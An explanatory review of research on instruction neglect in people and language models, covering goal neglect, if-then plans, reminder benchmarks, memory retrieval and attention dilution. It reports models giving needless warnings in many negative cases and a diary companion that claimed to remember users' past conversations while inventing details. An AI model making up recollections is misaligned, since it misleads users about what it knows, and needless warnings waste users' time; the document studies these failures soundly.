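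Duncan and colleagues suggest that a person is always choosing among many possible goals, some prompted by the surroundings and others by what the person is already doing. An instruction adds another goal, and in goal neglect that goal never gets enough weight to control what the person does. This explanation combines noticing an instruction with weighing it, but people may fail at different steps in different cases. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues write that the requirement seems to slip the person's mind, which sounds like a failure to notice. Luria's patients announced the rule at the moment it applied, so they had evidently noticed it and must have failed at a later step.

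Neglect also depends on how much the instructions contain. In another experiment in the early report, 38 adults did the letter task and also pressed a key whenever a dot appeared above or below the letters. Those who heard about the dots first missed an average of 3.17 of the main dots in the first block, compared with 6.61 for those who heard about them after the long explanation of the letter task. All of them could describe the dot rule afterwards. The groups were small, and the order of the instructions did not affect neglect of the plus and minus signs, so the researchers wanted to see the result repeated.

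In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) measured neglect on a larger scale. They taught 88 adults two tasks with five rules each, and let them begin only when they could state every rule. They counted a rule as neglected if the participant responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials where it applied. People neglected 28 percent of the rules. In 65 percent of those cases they still recalled the rule correctly at the end, and ordinary forgetting could account for the rest.

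People with higher scores on a test of reasoning with unfamiliar visual puzzles followed the rules better, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation was the same when the researchers excluded every rule that a participant could no longer describe, so differences in recall don't explain it. Earlier work by the same group found that people neglect a given rule more often when the instructions contain more rules in total, even if they know they won't need the others in the current block. Unused rules add nothing to the work of a trial, so a shortage of attention during the trial can't easily explain this. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues propose that people convert instructions into a mental program for the task when they first receive them, and that some parts of complicated instructions are left out of the program.

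### Planning the response in advance

People who know what they want to do but fail to start at the right moment may be able to prepare for that moment. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer described one way to do this in 1999. A goal intention states only the desired result, such as "I want to eat more fruit." An implementation intention adds when to act and what to do, such as "If I reach the cafeteria counter, then I will take an apple." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) describe this as delegating control over starting the action to a situation chosen beforehand.

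*Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* describes the two processes that researchers think are responsible. First, once the goal is active, the situation in the "if" part comes to mind more easily, so the person notices it sooner. Second, the plan strongly associates that situation with the action in the "then" part. The second process fits Peper and colleagues' finding that a reminder helped only when it included both the situation and the action.

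Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 independent tests with more than 8,000 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65, meaning that people with a plan scored 0.65 standard deviations higher on average than people without one. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 percent of people without one. Most of the control groups had also formed goal intentions, so the effect mostly reflects the benefit of adding a plan to a goal.

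A later meta-analysis covered 642 tests and found that planning had effects from 0.27 to 0.66 on what people thought, felt and did. At the bottom of that range, the average person with a plan does better than about 61 percent of people without one. Children seem to benefit less than the 2006 average suggests. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) combined 42 studies of nearly 13,000 children and found an effect of 0.31.

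The effect also shrinks under stricter measurement. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review of planning and health in which effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported their own behavior, but from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively. People who have made a plan may be inclined to report that they kept to it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (2026) reports that three successive meta-analyses on healthy eating arrived at 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, and that the last figure fell to 0.12 after a correction for publication bias, journals' tendency to print positive results. It adds that all three included other kinds of planning, so they may not describe if-then plans in particular. Two randomized trials in *Theory-Based Interventions Combining Mental Simulation and Planning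 Techniques to Improve Physical Activity* found no benefit, although they too tested planning combined with another technique.

In the analysis of 642 tests, plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. We would expect the first two results if a plan works by tying an action to an occasion. The third suggests that this tie is not always enough, since someone at the cafeteria counter may remember the plan to take the apple and still prefer the cake.

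## How far models' answers about an instruction exceed their use of it

Two benchmarks from 2026 each used the same conversations to test whether models could answer questions about a detail and whether they used it without being asked. Zhang and colleagues wrote conversations in which an early remark becomes important later, while Sumida and colleagues took moments from real conversations with a diary companion. Both found a large gap between answering and use. But the size of the gap depends a good deal on what counts as using a detail, and in some other systems the detail never reached the model.

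### Details mentioned in passing

The conversation about the cello in the taxi trunk is one of 488 scenarios in TriggerBench. In each, a user mentions something without asking for a reminder, the conversation moves on, and the user then says something that is harmless on its own but makes the earlier remark urgent. The model passes if its reply contains the right warning.

The scenarios come in five kinds. Some resemble the cello case: a user who is still sharing a screen with a client decides to open a banking site. Others involve deadlines, as when cell samples have to go into a centrifuge in 45 minutes and the user leaves for lunch after 38. In a third kind, the user sets a rule, such as no takeout order over $50, and later asks for an $85 sushi platter. The fourth kind involves interrupted tasks that the user may forget to resume. In the fifth, a programmer switches off security checks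 for debugging and forgets to turn them back on before releasing the code.

Zhang and colleagues made several versions of each scenario, for a total of 1,265 tasks. One version adds a competing request to the trigger, such as a question about Thai restaurants. Three of the five kinds of scenario have a negative version that removes the danger, for example by having the driver mention the cello first, so the model should give no warning. Every scenario except the programming ones has a matching direct question, such as "Where is the cello located?", which the researchers ask at the end of the same conversation.

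In the system prompt, the researchers told the models to watch for things the user had mentioned earlier that could become relevant, such as forgotten objects, approaching deadlines, rules about to be broken and unfinished tasks. They added that a heads-up is better than letting the user forget. (The programming assistant had a shorter prompt to the same effect.) This instruction stayed in the context throughout, so a model that didn't mention the cello had failed to apply it. However, the direct questions test only whether the model can state the fact, not whether it can state the instruction.

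The main result is that GPT-4o gave the right warning less often in longer conversations. It did so more than 90 percent of the time when it saw only the early remark and the trigger, but less than 40 percent of the time when the conversation ran to 100,000 tokens. It still had the information, since it answered at least 98 percent of the direct questions at every length up to 100,000 tokens. Its success when nothing stood between the two remarks shows that it was also able to connect them.

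Much of the decline happens at short lengths. At the benchmark's ordinary length of about 2,500 tokens, or a few pages, GPT-4o passed only 62.9 percent of the positive cases without a competing request. Extra reasoning helped but didn't remove the problem. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open model that reasons before it answers, still fell from 96 to 44 percent over the full range of lengths.

The decline was much smaller when the user had set a rule. GPT-4o still passed about 90 percent of those cases at 100,000 tokens, probably because their triggers tend to repeat words from the rule. Of the five kinds, these cases are the most like standing instructions, since the model has to notice when a rule it was given applies. The fall below 40 percent comes mostly from facts that nobody presented as rules and whose words the trigger didn't repeat, so it doesn't measure how often models neglect explicit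 rules.

### Asking for the reminder outright

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed only the early remark, adding a request for a heads-up if the user seemed to have forgotten. The request did not hint at what the trigger would be. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 then gave the right warning when there was no competing request.

| Kind of scenario | Mentioned only, ordinary length | With a request, ordinary length | Mentioned only, 40,000 tokens | With a request, 40,000 tokens |
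|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and states | 57.4% | 100% | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| Deadlines | 58.7% | 81.1% | 25.9% | 58.0% |
| The user's own rules | 96.2% | 99.2% | 90.2% | 98.5% |
| Interrupted tasks | 96.4% | 98.2% | 73.2% | 89.3% |

The system prompt already contained a general instruction to give such warnings, but a request attached to the particular fact worked much better. Unlike the if-then plans that help people, the request did not have to specify when to act. This may be because it marks the fact as something to act on from the moment it appears.

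Feng and colleagues found that models were good at recalling preferences that users had stated explicitly, yet the gap between recalling preferences and acting on them was widest for these. Someone who says "I'm allergic to pollen" has made the fact easy to look up but hasn't asked the model to do anything.

By contrast, a competing request made the model much less likely to mention an unfinished task. When the user returned from an interruption, GPT-4.1 reminded them of the task in 96.4 percent of cases. When the same message also contained an unrelated request, the figure fell to 23.2 percent, and at 40,000 tokens it was zero. The researchers kept the original wording of the trigger and only added to it, so the added request must be responsible. It may have hijacked the model's attention, as they say, or the model may have noticed the unfinished task and concluded that the user had moved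 on. In one scenario, a manager who had been drafting a colleague's performance review comes back and asks for a report template, and it would not be absurd for an assistant to provide only the template.

Having to solve another task also interferes with how models follow explicit rules, though less severely. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, it made models comply with formatting rules 2 to 21 percent less often.

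Zhang and colleagues increased the load by placing a competition mathematics problem between the early remark and the trigger. They tested Qwen3-235B-Thinking on 30 problems combined with 100 scenarios. The model gave the right warning about 76 percent of the time after problems that took about 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 40 percent of the time after those that took 50,000. Difficulty seemed to matter as well as length. In runs with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the model gave the warning 47.1 percent of the time when it had solved the problem and 37.8 percent of the time when it had not.

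The researchers suggest that a hard problem uses up the model's spare reasoning capacity. But they left all the reasoning in the context, so a simpler explanation may be that 40,000 tokens of failed attempts are more distracting than 40,000 tokens of steady progress.

### Warnings that nobody needs

A model that warned about everything would pass every positive case. The negative cases are there to catch this, and they change the ranking of the models considerably. These are the results at the ordinary length:

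| Model | Warned when it should | Warned despite a competing request | Stayed silent when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 caught nearly every real risk, but it also gave a needless warning in 56 percent of the negative cases. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong reasoning models default to always giving reminders. But GPT-5.2's results at two reasoning levels don't support blaming the reasoning itself, because the model was already inclined to warn at the lower level. With more reasoning, it caught more risks and stayed silent about as often as before.

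The researchers may have encouraged these false alarms by telling the models that a heads-up was better than letting the user forget. Some are also mild, such as mentioning the cello again after the driver has done so, which wastes a second of the user's time. But the benchmark also includes cases where a false alarm would be a real error, such as objecting to a $25 sandwich because of a $50 limit.

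To test whether different instructions would correct the balance between missed warnings and false alarms, the researchers reran 260 tasks. When they told GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant" and remind users at the slightest hint of relevance, its score rose from 60 to 88 percent on the plain positive cases but fell from 88.3 to 53.3 percent on the negative cases. They gave GPT-5.2 the opposite instruction and told it that false alarms would count heavily against it. Its score rose from 41.7 to 55 percent on the negative cases but fell from 92 to 57 percent on positive cases with a competing request. Both instructions mostly changed how readily the model warned users and did little to improve its ability to tell when a warning was due.

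The request attached to a particular fact did better in this respect. In the scenarios about objects and states, it raised GPT-4.1's correct warnings by 43 points and its false alarms by only 9. The experiments used different models and mixtures of tasks, so the comparison only suggests that the specific request improved the model's judgment rather than just making it warn more often.

*The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) reports that a separate benchmark, PM-Bench, shows the same trade-off, and that a study of other assistants that offer reminders found false-alarm rates above 50 percent.

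GPT-4o graded the replies in TriggerBench, including its own. Self-grading is less of a concern here because the grader only had to check whether each reply contained a particular reminder. Two of the researchers also labeled 104 replies, and one agreed with the grader on 94.2 percent of them and the other on 93.3 percent. They had helped build the benchmark, so they weren't neutral, but errors of that size could not produce a drop from over 90 percent to under 40.

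### When users hint at earlier conversations

The constructed scenarios do not show whether the gap appears in ordinary use. Sumida and colleagues had 40 people use a diary companion, built on GPT-4.1-mini, for four months. They searched all 1,872 sessions for moments when a user referred to something from an earlier conversation and found 72 that they could turn into tests. In 62 of these, the user returned to an earlier topic, often with a phrase like "As I mentioned before". In the other 10, the user asked whether the companion remembered.

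For each moment, the researchers wrote questions about the relevant facts, 316 in total, then rebuilt the context with every earlier turn included. GPT-4.1-mini answered 78.8 percent of the questions correctly when asked directly, but its conversational replies referred to only 7.9 percent of those facts.

This 71-point gap overstates the problem, because a good reply doesn't have to mention every fact. Each moment had more than four questions on average, and the companion's instructions called for replies of one or two sentences. A companion that worked exactly one fact into every reply would score 23 percent on this measure, even though most people would say it had an excellent memory.

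The objection doesn't apply to another of the researchers' measurements, in which a model judged whether each reply showed any memory of the topic at all. A single sentence could show this, but only 16 of the 72 replies (22.2 percent) did.

This fairer measure is less reliable. When two people first judged whether replies showed memory of the topic, one said yes to 72.2 percent and the other to 22.5 percent. Results from model judges varied just as widely. GPT-5.4-nano labeled 25.4 percent of a set of GPT-4.1-mini's replies as showing memory, while the larger GPT-5.4 labeled 76.1 percent of the same replies that way. Two new annotators, given some worked examples, agreed on 78.6 percent of a sample of 56 replies. Judges agree much more often on whether a reply contains a specific fact, but that measure penalizes short replies.

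It helps to look at what the replies actually contained. Sumida and colleagues sorted all 72:

| What the reply did | Replies |
|---|---|
| Responded generically, ignoring the earlier conversation | 28 |
| Recalled only the gist | 19 |
| Claimed to remember but made up details | 17 |
| Recalled the details correctly | 6 |
| Admitted that it didn't remember | 2 |

If getting the gist counts as success, 25 of the 72 replies succeeded, or about 35 percent, which is well above 7.9 percent but still a minority. The 17 replies with made-up details are the hardest to excuse. The full record was in the model's context, and brevity evidently wasn't the reason the true details were missing, since these replies included invented details about the past. The generic replies are more ambiguous, because some may have been pleasant to receive.

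Users' ratings are weak evidence that they minded when the companion didn't show memory of the topic. They rated sessions in which it did 0.56 standard deviations higher, relative to each user's own average, than sessions in which it didn't. But only 48 sessions had usable ratings, the companion showed memory in only 11 of them, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' main model. The companion's accuracy on direct questions had no detectable relation to satisfaction.

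More information in the context did not help either. In the study, the companion ran with seven amounts of memory, from a short summary to the full history. As the amount increased, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on direct questions rose from 44.9 to 78.8 percent, but the share of replies that showed memory stayed between 22 and 28 percent. If missing information were the main obstacle, this share should have risen as well.

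The users in these moments cued the memory indirectly, so the moments don't fully test what models use unasked. Replies showed memory of the topic more often when the cue was stronger. About half did when users asked "Do you remember...?", compared with about a fifth when users only referred back to the topic, though the first figure comes from only 10 moments. With no hint at all, models would presumably use even less, but it would also be harder to say that a reply should have mentioned anything.

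The companion sometimes raised earlier topics on its own, and the results show that false alarms also do harm outside benchmarks. A model judge rated 9 of 70 such remarks as badly timed, for instance because they interrupted a subject the user had just opened. In the 8 sessions that had badly timed remarks and usable ratings, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation below the user's average. Well-timed remarks brought no measurable benefit.

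### Missing from the input, or present and unused

Many assistants store earlier conversations outside the context and retrieve only the passages that resemble the user's latest message. This makes the asked test misleading, because a direct question is also an excellent search query. The system finds the fact when someone asks about it and misses it otherwise, so the model reads a different context in each case. This violates Tulving and Pearlstone's condition that everything must be the same until the test begins.

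*Keep It InMind* (2026) reports an extreme case. Most of the memory systems it tested answered direct requests for a fact almost perfectly, but when the user's message made the fact relevant only indirectly, the fact reached the model's context in only 0.8 to 12 percent of runs. One system could state a user's tree-nut allergy on request but still recommended macarons, which are made with almonds. To the user, this looks like a model failing to use an instruction in its context, but the allergy probably never reached the context of the model that wrote the recommendation.

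Zhang and colleagues describe a similar failure. A user had mentioned a yearly anniversary toast at 4:45 PM. Later, after an afternoon of sorting camera files, the user asked what time it was. Three memory systems searched for related passages and returned remarks about photography. A fourth succeeded because it permanently kept a short list of important facts in the system prompt. It scored 62.3 percent across the benchmark, compared with 60 percent for the same model given the whole conversation and 51.6 percent for plain search.

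Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Remember*, studied a system that plays fictional characters in long-running conversations. They took 100 replies that had failed to reflect a relevant memory and checked whether the model's input had contained it. The memory was missing in 36 cases and present in the other 64.

The 64 percent doesn't estimate how often this happens in general, because the researchers chose fixed numbers of failures from each of five categories. They also audited their own system, which finds memories better than competing systems do and so fails less often at that step. The 64 cases include both memories the model never noticed and ones it noticed but misapplied.

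In a cleaner test from the same study, the researchers gave the model the right memories. It answered 96.7 percent of direct questions correctly, but in the 176 situations those questions were about, its replies reflected the memory only 55.7 percent of the time. A reply didn't have to mention the past to count as a success. If a user had once asked a character to keep some distance, a reply that kept that distance counted. This deals with the objection about unmentioned facts better than the diary study could. The model did worst at adapting to users' established preferences, succeeding in 7 of 35 situations. The judge was again a model, which agreed with human annotators on 80 percent of a small sample.

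In other systems, the search for memories loses more than the model does. Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGMA*, simulated users who ask for advice that depends on their earlier conversations. They followed each relevant piece of evidence through three steps, so the shares multiply:

share of evidence that reaches the reply = share stored × share of that retrieved × share of that used

One test involves a user who proposes a decision that conflicts with how their habits have developed over the past year. The memory system A-MEM stored 99.1 percent of the evidence for these cases and retrieved 48.9 percent of what it had stored, and the model used 63.3 percent of what it received. About 31 percent of the evidence therefore reached the reply. Retrieval lost about 51 percent of the total, and the model left another 18 percent unused. The balance between these two losses depends on how hard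 the evidence is to find, even within one system. In cases where the user misremembered a specific event, A-MEM lost 18 percent at retrieval and the model left 27 percent unused.

Supplying the right conversations did not solve the problem in this study either. For advice that depended on a user's changing priorities, GPT-5-mini gave suitable answers 78 percent of the time when it had all the relevant sessions, but it supported them with the evidence only 17 percent of the time. With a short summary of the same evidence, the figures were 99 and 86 percent. The model could use the facts once they had been picked out of the surrounding conversation, but Yu and colleagues wrote the summaries to contain the key information for the advice, so the model had less to work out for itself.

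*One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), which tests assistants that serve groups of people, paired each request for help with a direct question about the same memory. Across six memory systems, 21 to 27 percent of the pairs involved a memory that the system could recall but didn't use. For models with the full history in context, the range was 11 to 16 percent. The lower range is the better estimate of how often models leave a memory in their context unused, because nothing can be missing from the input when they have the full history.

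*PReMind* (2026) studies things in images that are dangerous to a particular user because of a personal fact stored in the model's memory. Among the failures its researchers could classify, the model did not search its memory in 7 and did not apply the fact in 60. The 60 may include searches that returned the wrong entry, so it is an upper limit on the cases where the fact was present but unused.

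### Results on newer models

The most striking results come from older models, GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025). Both benchmarks also include newer models, whose results differ from those of the older ones, but not in the same way on each benchmark.

On TriggerBench, GPT-5.2 fails to warn much less often than GPT-4.1. With high reasoning and a context of 40,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave the right warning in 92.6 percent of the plain positive cases and in 78.3 percent of those with a competing request. GPT-4.1 did so in 51.2 and 23.2 percent. But GPT-5.2 also gave needless warnings in 60 percent of the negative cases at that length. Its main difficulty is now recognizing when an earlier detail has stopped mattering, rather than recalling the detail.

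The diary conversations show slower progress. These are the results with the full history in context:

| Model | Questions answered when asked | Facts mentioned in the reply | Replies showing memory of the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.8% | 7.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 7.6% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.9% | 13.6% | 52.1% |

GPT-5.5 is only slightly better than GPT-4.1-mini at answering questions, but its replies show memory of the topic more than twice as often. Using memory is evidently a separate ability from recall, and can improve while recall stays about the same. Nearly half of GPT-5.5's replies still show no memory of something the user has just alluded to.

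Sumida and colleagues also told GPT-5.5 to check for references to earlier conversations before it replied. The share of replies showing memory rose from 47.9 to 72.6 percent, but part of this gain is probably an artifact of the judging. The same instruction raised the score by 16.4 points even when the context held only a short summary with few of the relevant details. The researchers think the judge gives credit for phrases such as "As you mentioned", whether or not anything accurate follows. With the full history, the share of specific facts that GPT-5.5 mentioned reached 24.6 percent, about what one fact per reply would produce.

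## How a model finds an instruction: wording, position and length

In TriggerBench, models did unusually well when the trigger repeated words from a rule, and otherwise missed more often as conversations grew longer. Both patterns fit the way language models use their context. Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks in which a mechanism called attention sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one.

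### Attention as matching

A transformer represents every token as a list of numbers and updates these lists through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes three more lists for each token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what would be useful at that position, the key describes what the token has to offer, and the value is the information the token passes on. To score an earlier token, the model multiplies the current query by that token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. The score is high when the two are alike. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one, as Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, set out:

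share of a token = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all the tokens)

Finally, the model mixes the values in proportion to the shares, so a token with a 1 percent share contributes 1 percent of the mixture.

A toy calculation shows what this can do to an instruction. Suppose the travel assistant is about to write a price, and a single token stands for the rule about tax. That token gets a score of *s*, and each of the other *n* − 1 tokens gets a score of zero. Since e^0 is 1, the share of the rule is

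e^*s* ÷ (e^*s* + *n* − 1)

| Score of the rule (*s*) | Share at 1,000 tokens | Share at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 75% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 96% | 18% |
| 12 | 99% | 62% |

With a score of 6, the rule gets 403 times the weight of any other single token. At 100,000 tokens it is still by far the best match, but the other tokens' combined weight is so much larger that the rule has almost no influence.

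A direct question works like a rise in *s*. When the customer asks whether the assistant has a rule about quoting prices, the queries the model then computes probably resemble the tax rule's key much more than those it computes while copying a nightly rate from a hotel listing. At 100,000 tokens, raising *s* from 6 to 10 multiplies the rule's share of attention by 45. The same rule in the same place could therefore dominate the answer when the customer asks about it and hardly affect the answer otherwise.

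Bansal and colleagues prove a more general version. If *m* other tokens have scores no more than Δ below the target's, the target's share of attention can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 + *m*e^−Δ). To guarantee the target a fixed share, its lead over the other tokens must grow with the logarithm of the text's length. In the toy example, the lead must grow by about 4.6 points when the text goes from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that, because models can't raise scores forever, attention in a standard transformer must eventually spread out as the text grows. The proof doesn't show whether this happens at lengths that matter in practice.

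Real contexts also contain tokens that match the query well for the wrong reason. In the toy example, one such token with a score of 6 takes as much attention as 403 neutral tokens. An assistant about to quote a price may have dozens of listed prices in its context, and these could match its query better than a sentence about tax does.

The toy is much simpler than a real model, which has many attention heads in each layer, each with its own queries and keys. One head that finds the rule may be enough. A real model also has many layers, so later tokens can absorb the content of the rule and pass it on even if the model barely attends to the original words when writing. Training can also sharpen attention. In *FocuSFT* (2026), a training method designed to counter dilution raised the share of attention on the content of the context from 13.5 to 41.4 percent in a sample conversation. Other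 work changes the attention formula. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), which identifies dilution as the main obstacle to searching a million tokens, tests a version that multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the amount of text. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens exactly zero attention. The percentages in the table therefore don't predict the behavior of any actual model, but they show how an instruction can be present, and even be the best match, without having much effect.

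### Lost in the middle

Before researchers looked closely at wording, the best-known explanation for neglected text was its position. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each to a model along with a set of short Wikipedia passages. One passage contained the answer. The others came from a search system that picked relevant-looking passages without the answer. The researchers then moved the useful passage around. With 20 passages, about 3,000 tokens in all, GPT-3.5-Turbo did best when the useful one came first:

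| Position of the useful passage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% |
| 5th | 57.2% |
| 10th | 53.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% |
| 20th | 63.2% |

With no passages, the model got 56.1 percent right from what it had learned in training. It did worse than that when given 20 passages with the answer in the middle. With only the useful passage, it got 88.3 percent. The effect varied a lot between models even then, and Claude-1.3's scores on the same test stayed between 55.9 and 60.1 percent.

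A second experiment required only matching strings. The models received a list of random codes, each paired with another code, and had to give the partner of one of them. Some models still did badly when the requested pair was in the middle of the list, and the accuracy of one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 percent in the worst position on a list of 300 pairs. When the researchers put the requested code before the list as well as after it, the same model got everything right. A model of this kind can use only earlier text as it processes each part of its input, so without that change it has to process the whole list before it reaches the requested code. But the change made little difference to performance on the questions about Wikipedia passages, perhaps because recognizing an answer takes more than matching a string.

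Researchers have proposed several causes for the U-shaped curve. One is causal masking, the rule that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes an analysis in which this rule favors the beginning of a text, because later tokens take in information from the early ones at each layer. The way many models encode distance favors the end, because it weakens the influence of distant tokens. Together, the two effects would leave the middle with the least influence.

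Attention sinks may also contribute. Attention shares must add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, and models learn to put the surplus on the first few tokens, whatever they are. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) lists these sinks among the sources of position-dependent attention. They don't help the model read an instruction near the start, and they take up attention that could have gone elsewhere. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that if a sink takes half the total, the useful tokens in a very long text have only the other half to share.

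A third proposed cause is the training data, which may rarely require models to use a detail from the middle of a long text. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers lay in short segments anywhere in long synthetic contexts. This removed most of the loss in the middle. The architecture stayed the same, so training can largely make up for any bias it creates.

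The U shape does not always hold in longer contexts. When *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens, models mostly favored the most recent text and often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. System prompts come first, so they would have the best position on the 2023 curve but often the worst in these longer tests.

The effect of position has nearly disappeared in current models, at least in short contexts. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 documents and 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the difference between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. A 2.1-point gap is about ten questions out of 500 and could be mostly noise. Some gaps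 are larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

Twenty documents are much shorter than a long working session, so these results don't show that position has stopped mattering at 100,000 tokens. But they make position an unlikely explanation for failures in short conversations, such as GPT-4o's in TriggerBench at about 2,500 tokens, where there isn't much text before or after the instruction.

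### Questions that share no words with the answer

Most tests of long contexts hide a sentence in a long text and use nearly the same words in the question about it. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap. One of its hidden sentences says that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The two share no important words, so the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version replaces Dresden with the state of Saxony, so the model also has to connect the city to the state.

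The researchers also tested versions of these questions that restored some of the overlap. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B with 32,000 tokens of text:

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Direct, in the words of the sentence | 98.5% |
| One step, no shared words | 56.2% |
| One step, overlap restored | 93.1% |
| Two steps, no shared words | 25.9% |
| Two steps, overlap restored | 87.2% |

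The model's answers to the direct question show that the sentence was available to it, and its answers to the versions with restored overlap show that it could usually get from the opera house to Dresden and Saxony. Most of the failures therefore came from not finding the sentence. Gick and Holyoak used the same reasoning in their hint experiments. Restoring the overlap may make a question easier in other ways, so the difference between the versions is an upper estimate of how much the matching words helped.

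The strongest models did almost perfectly on short texts, so ignorance of geography can't explain their failures either. GPT-4o got 99.3 percent right on short texts and 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens. The toy calculation leads us to expect this drop, because a weak match is enough in a short text but is outweighed by the rest of a long one. A strong match is enough in both. Modarressi and colleagues also found that an irrelevant sentence containing a word from the question made the models do worse, as a high-scoring rival would.

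Later models do better but still have the problem. GPT-4.1 scored 64.7 percent at 128,000 tokens, while GPT-4o scored 69.7 percent at 32,000. Small models still do poorly on this task. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6 percent at 4,000 tokens to 4 percent at 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering task, it fell only from 85.2 to 75.4 percent over the same range.

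The model can still infer from each of these questions that there is something to find. Someone who asks which character has been to Dresden is at least asking for a character, whereas a customer who requests three nights under $600 gives no sign that a rule exists. The benchmark removes the verbal cue but still asks a question, and models would probably do worse without one. However, developers train models specifically to follow system prompts, which might make a rule easier to find than a stray sentence about an opera house.

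### Length and competition

If a strong match still draws attention in a long text, length alone should do little harm when the question is worded like the answer. Liu (2026), who did not work on the 2023 study, tested this on five small open models in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code in the same words. When Liu surrounded the statement with neutral text, such as random words or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96 percent of the time at every length up to 32,000 tokens. In the toy example, a token with a score of 15 would keep 99 percent of the attention at that length.

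Liu then filled the same space with statements of the same form, about the codes of rivers and other things. Accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Nearly all of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. Statements that had the same form but named something else reduced accuracy very little.

No reader could reliably pick the intended code from a context that gives several for the river and marks none as correct, so the fall in accuracy is less alarming than it looks. At 32,000 tokens, the average context held about 50 such contradictions. The experiment is more informative about attention. Liu measured how much attention the models gave to the original statement in each of 126,473 trials, and this accounted for 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much probability the correct code lost, compared with 2 to 8 percent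 for the logarithm of the context length. Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance barely fell until its attention to the statement dropped to about 0.35, and then it fell quickly. Liu didn't change the attention directly, so the result is a correlation. In contexts without contradictions, attention explained at most 10 percent of the variation.

In other experiments, a longer context lowered accuracy even when a model could recite everything it needed. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put a problem at the start of the context and the question at the end, with essays in between. In a separate run, they told Llama-3.1-8B to repeat the problem and question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays in between, it did so perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy at solving the problems fell by 24.2 percent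 compared with the short version.

Du and colleagues conclude that failed retrieval can't be responsible. But the instruction to repeat the problem is itself a cue, as in any test that asks for the information, and the model didn't have that cue while solving the problem. One of their examples is better evidence for their conclusion, because the model failed to use a fact it had already written in its reasoning. The problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 + 46. With 25,000 blank spaces before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, then three lines later that it did not have the value of x2 and couldn't find x3.

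Du and colleagues blocked all attention to the filler to rule out distraction, while keeping the distance between problem and question. The two models they tested still lost at least 7.9 points on every task at 30,000 tokens. Liu got similar losses on multiple-choice questions but disputes what they mean. On the test with the secret codes, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 points at 32,000 tokens when the filler was blocked, but none when the same filler was visible. Training never includes long gaps with nothing readable in them, so the blocking itself may lower scores.

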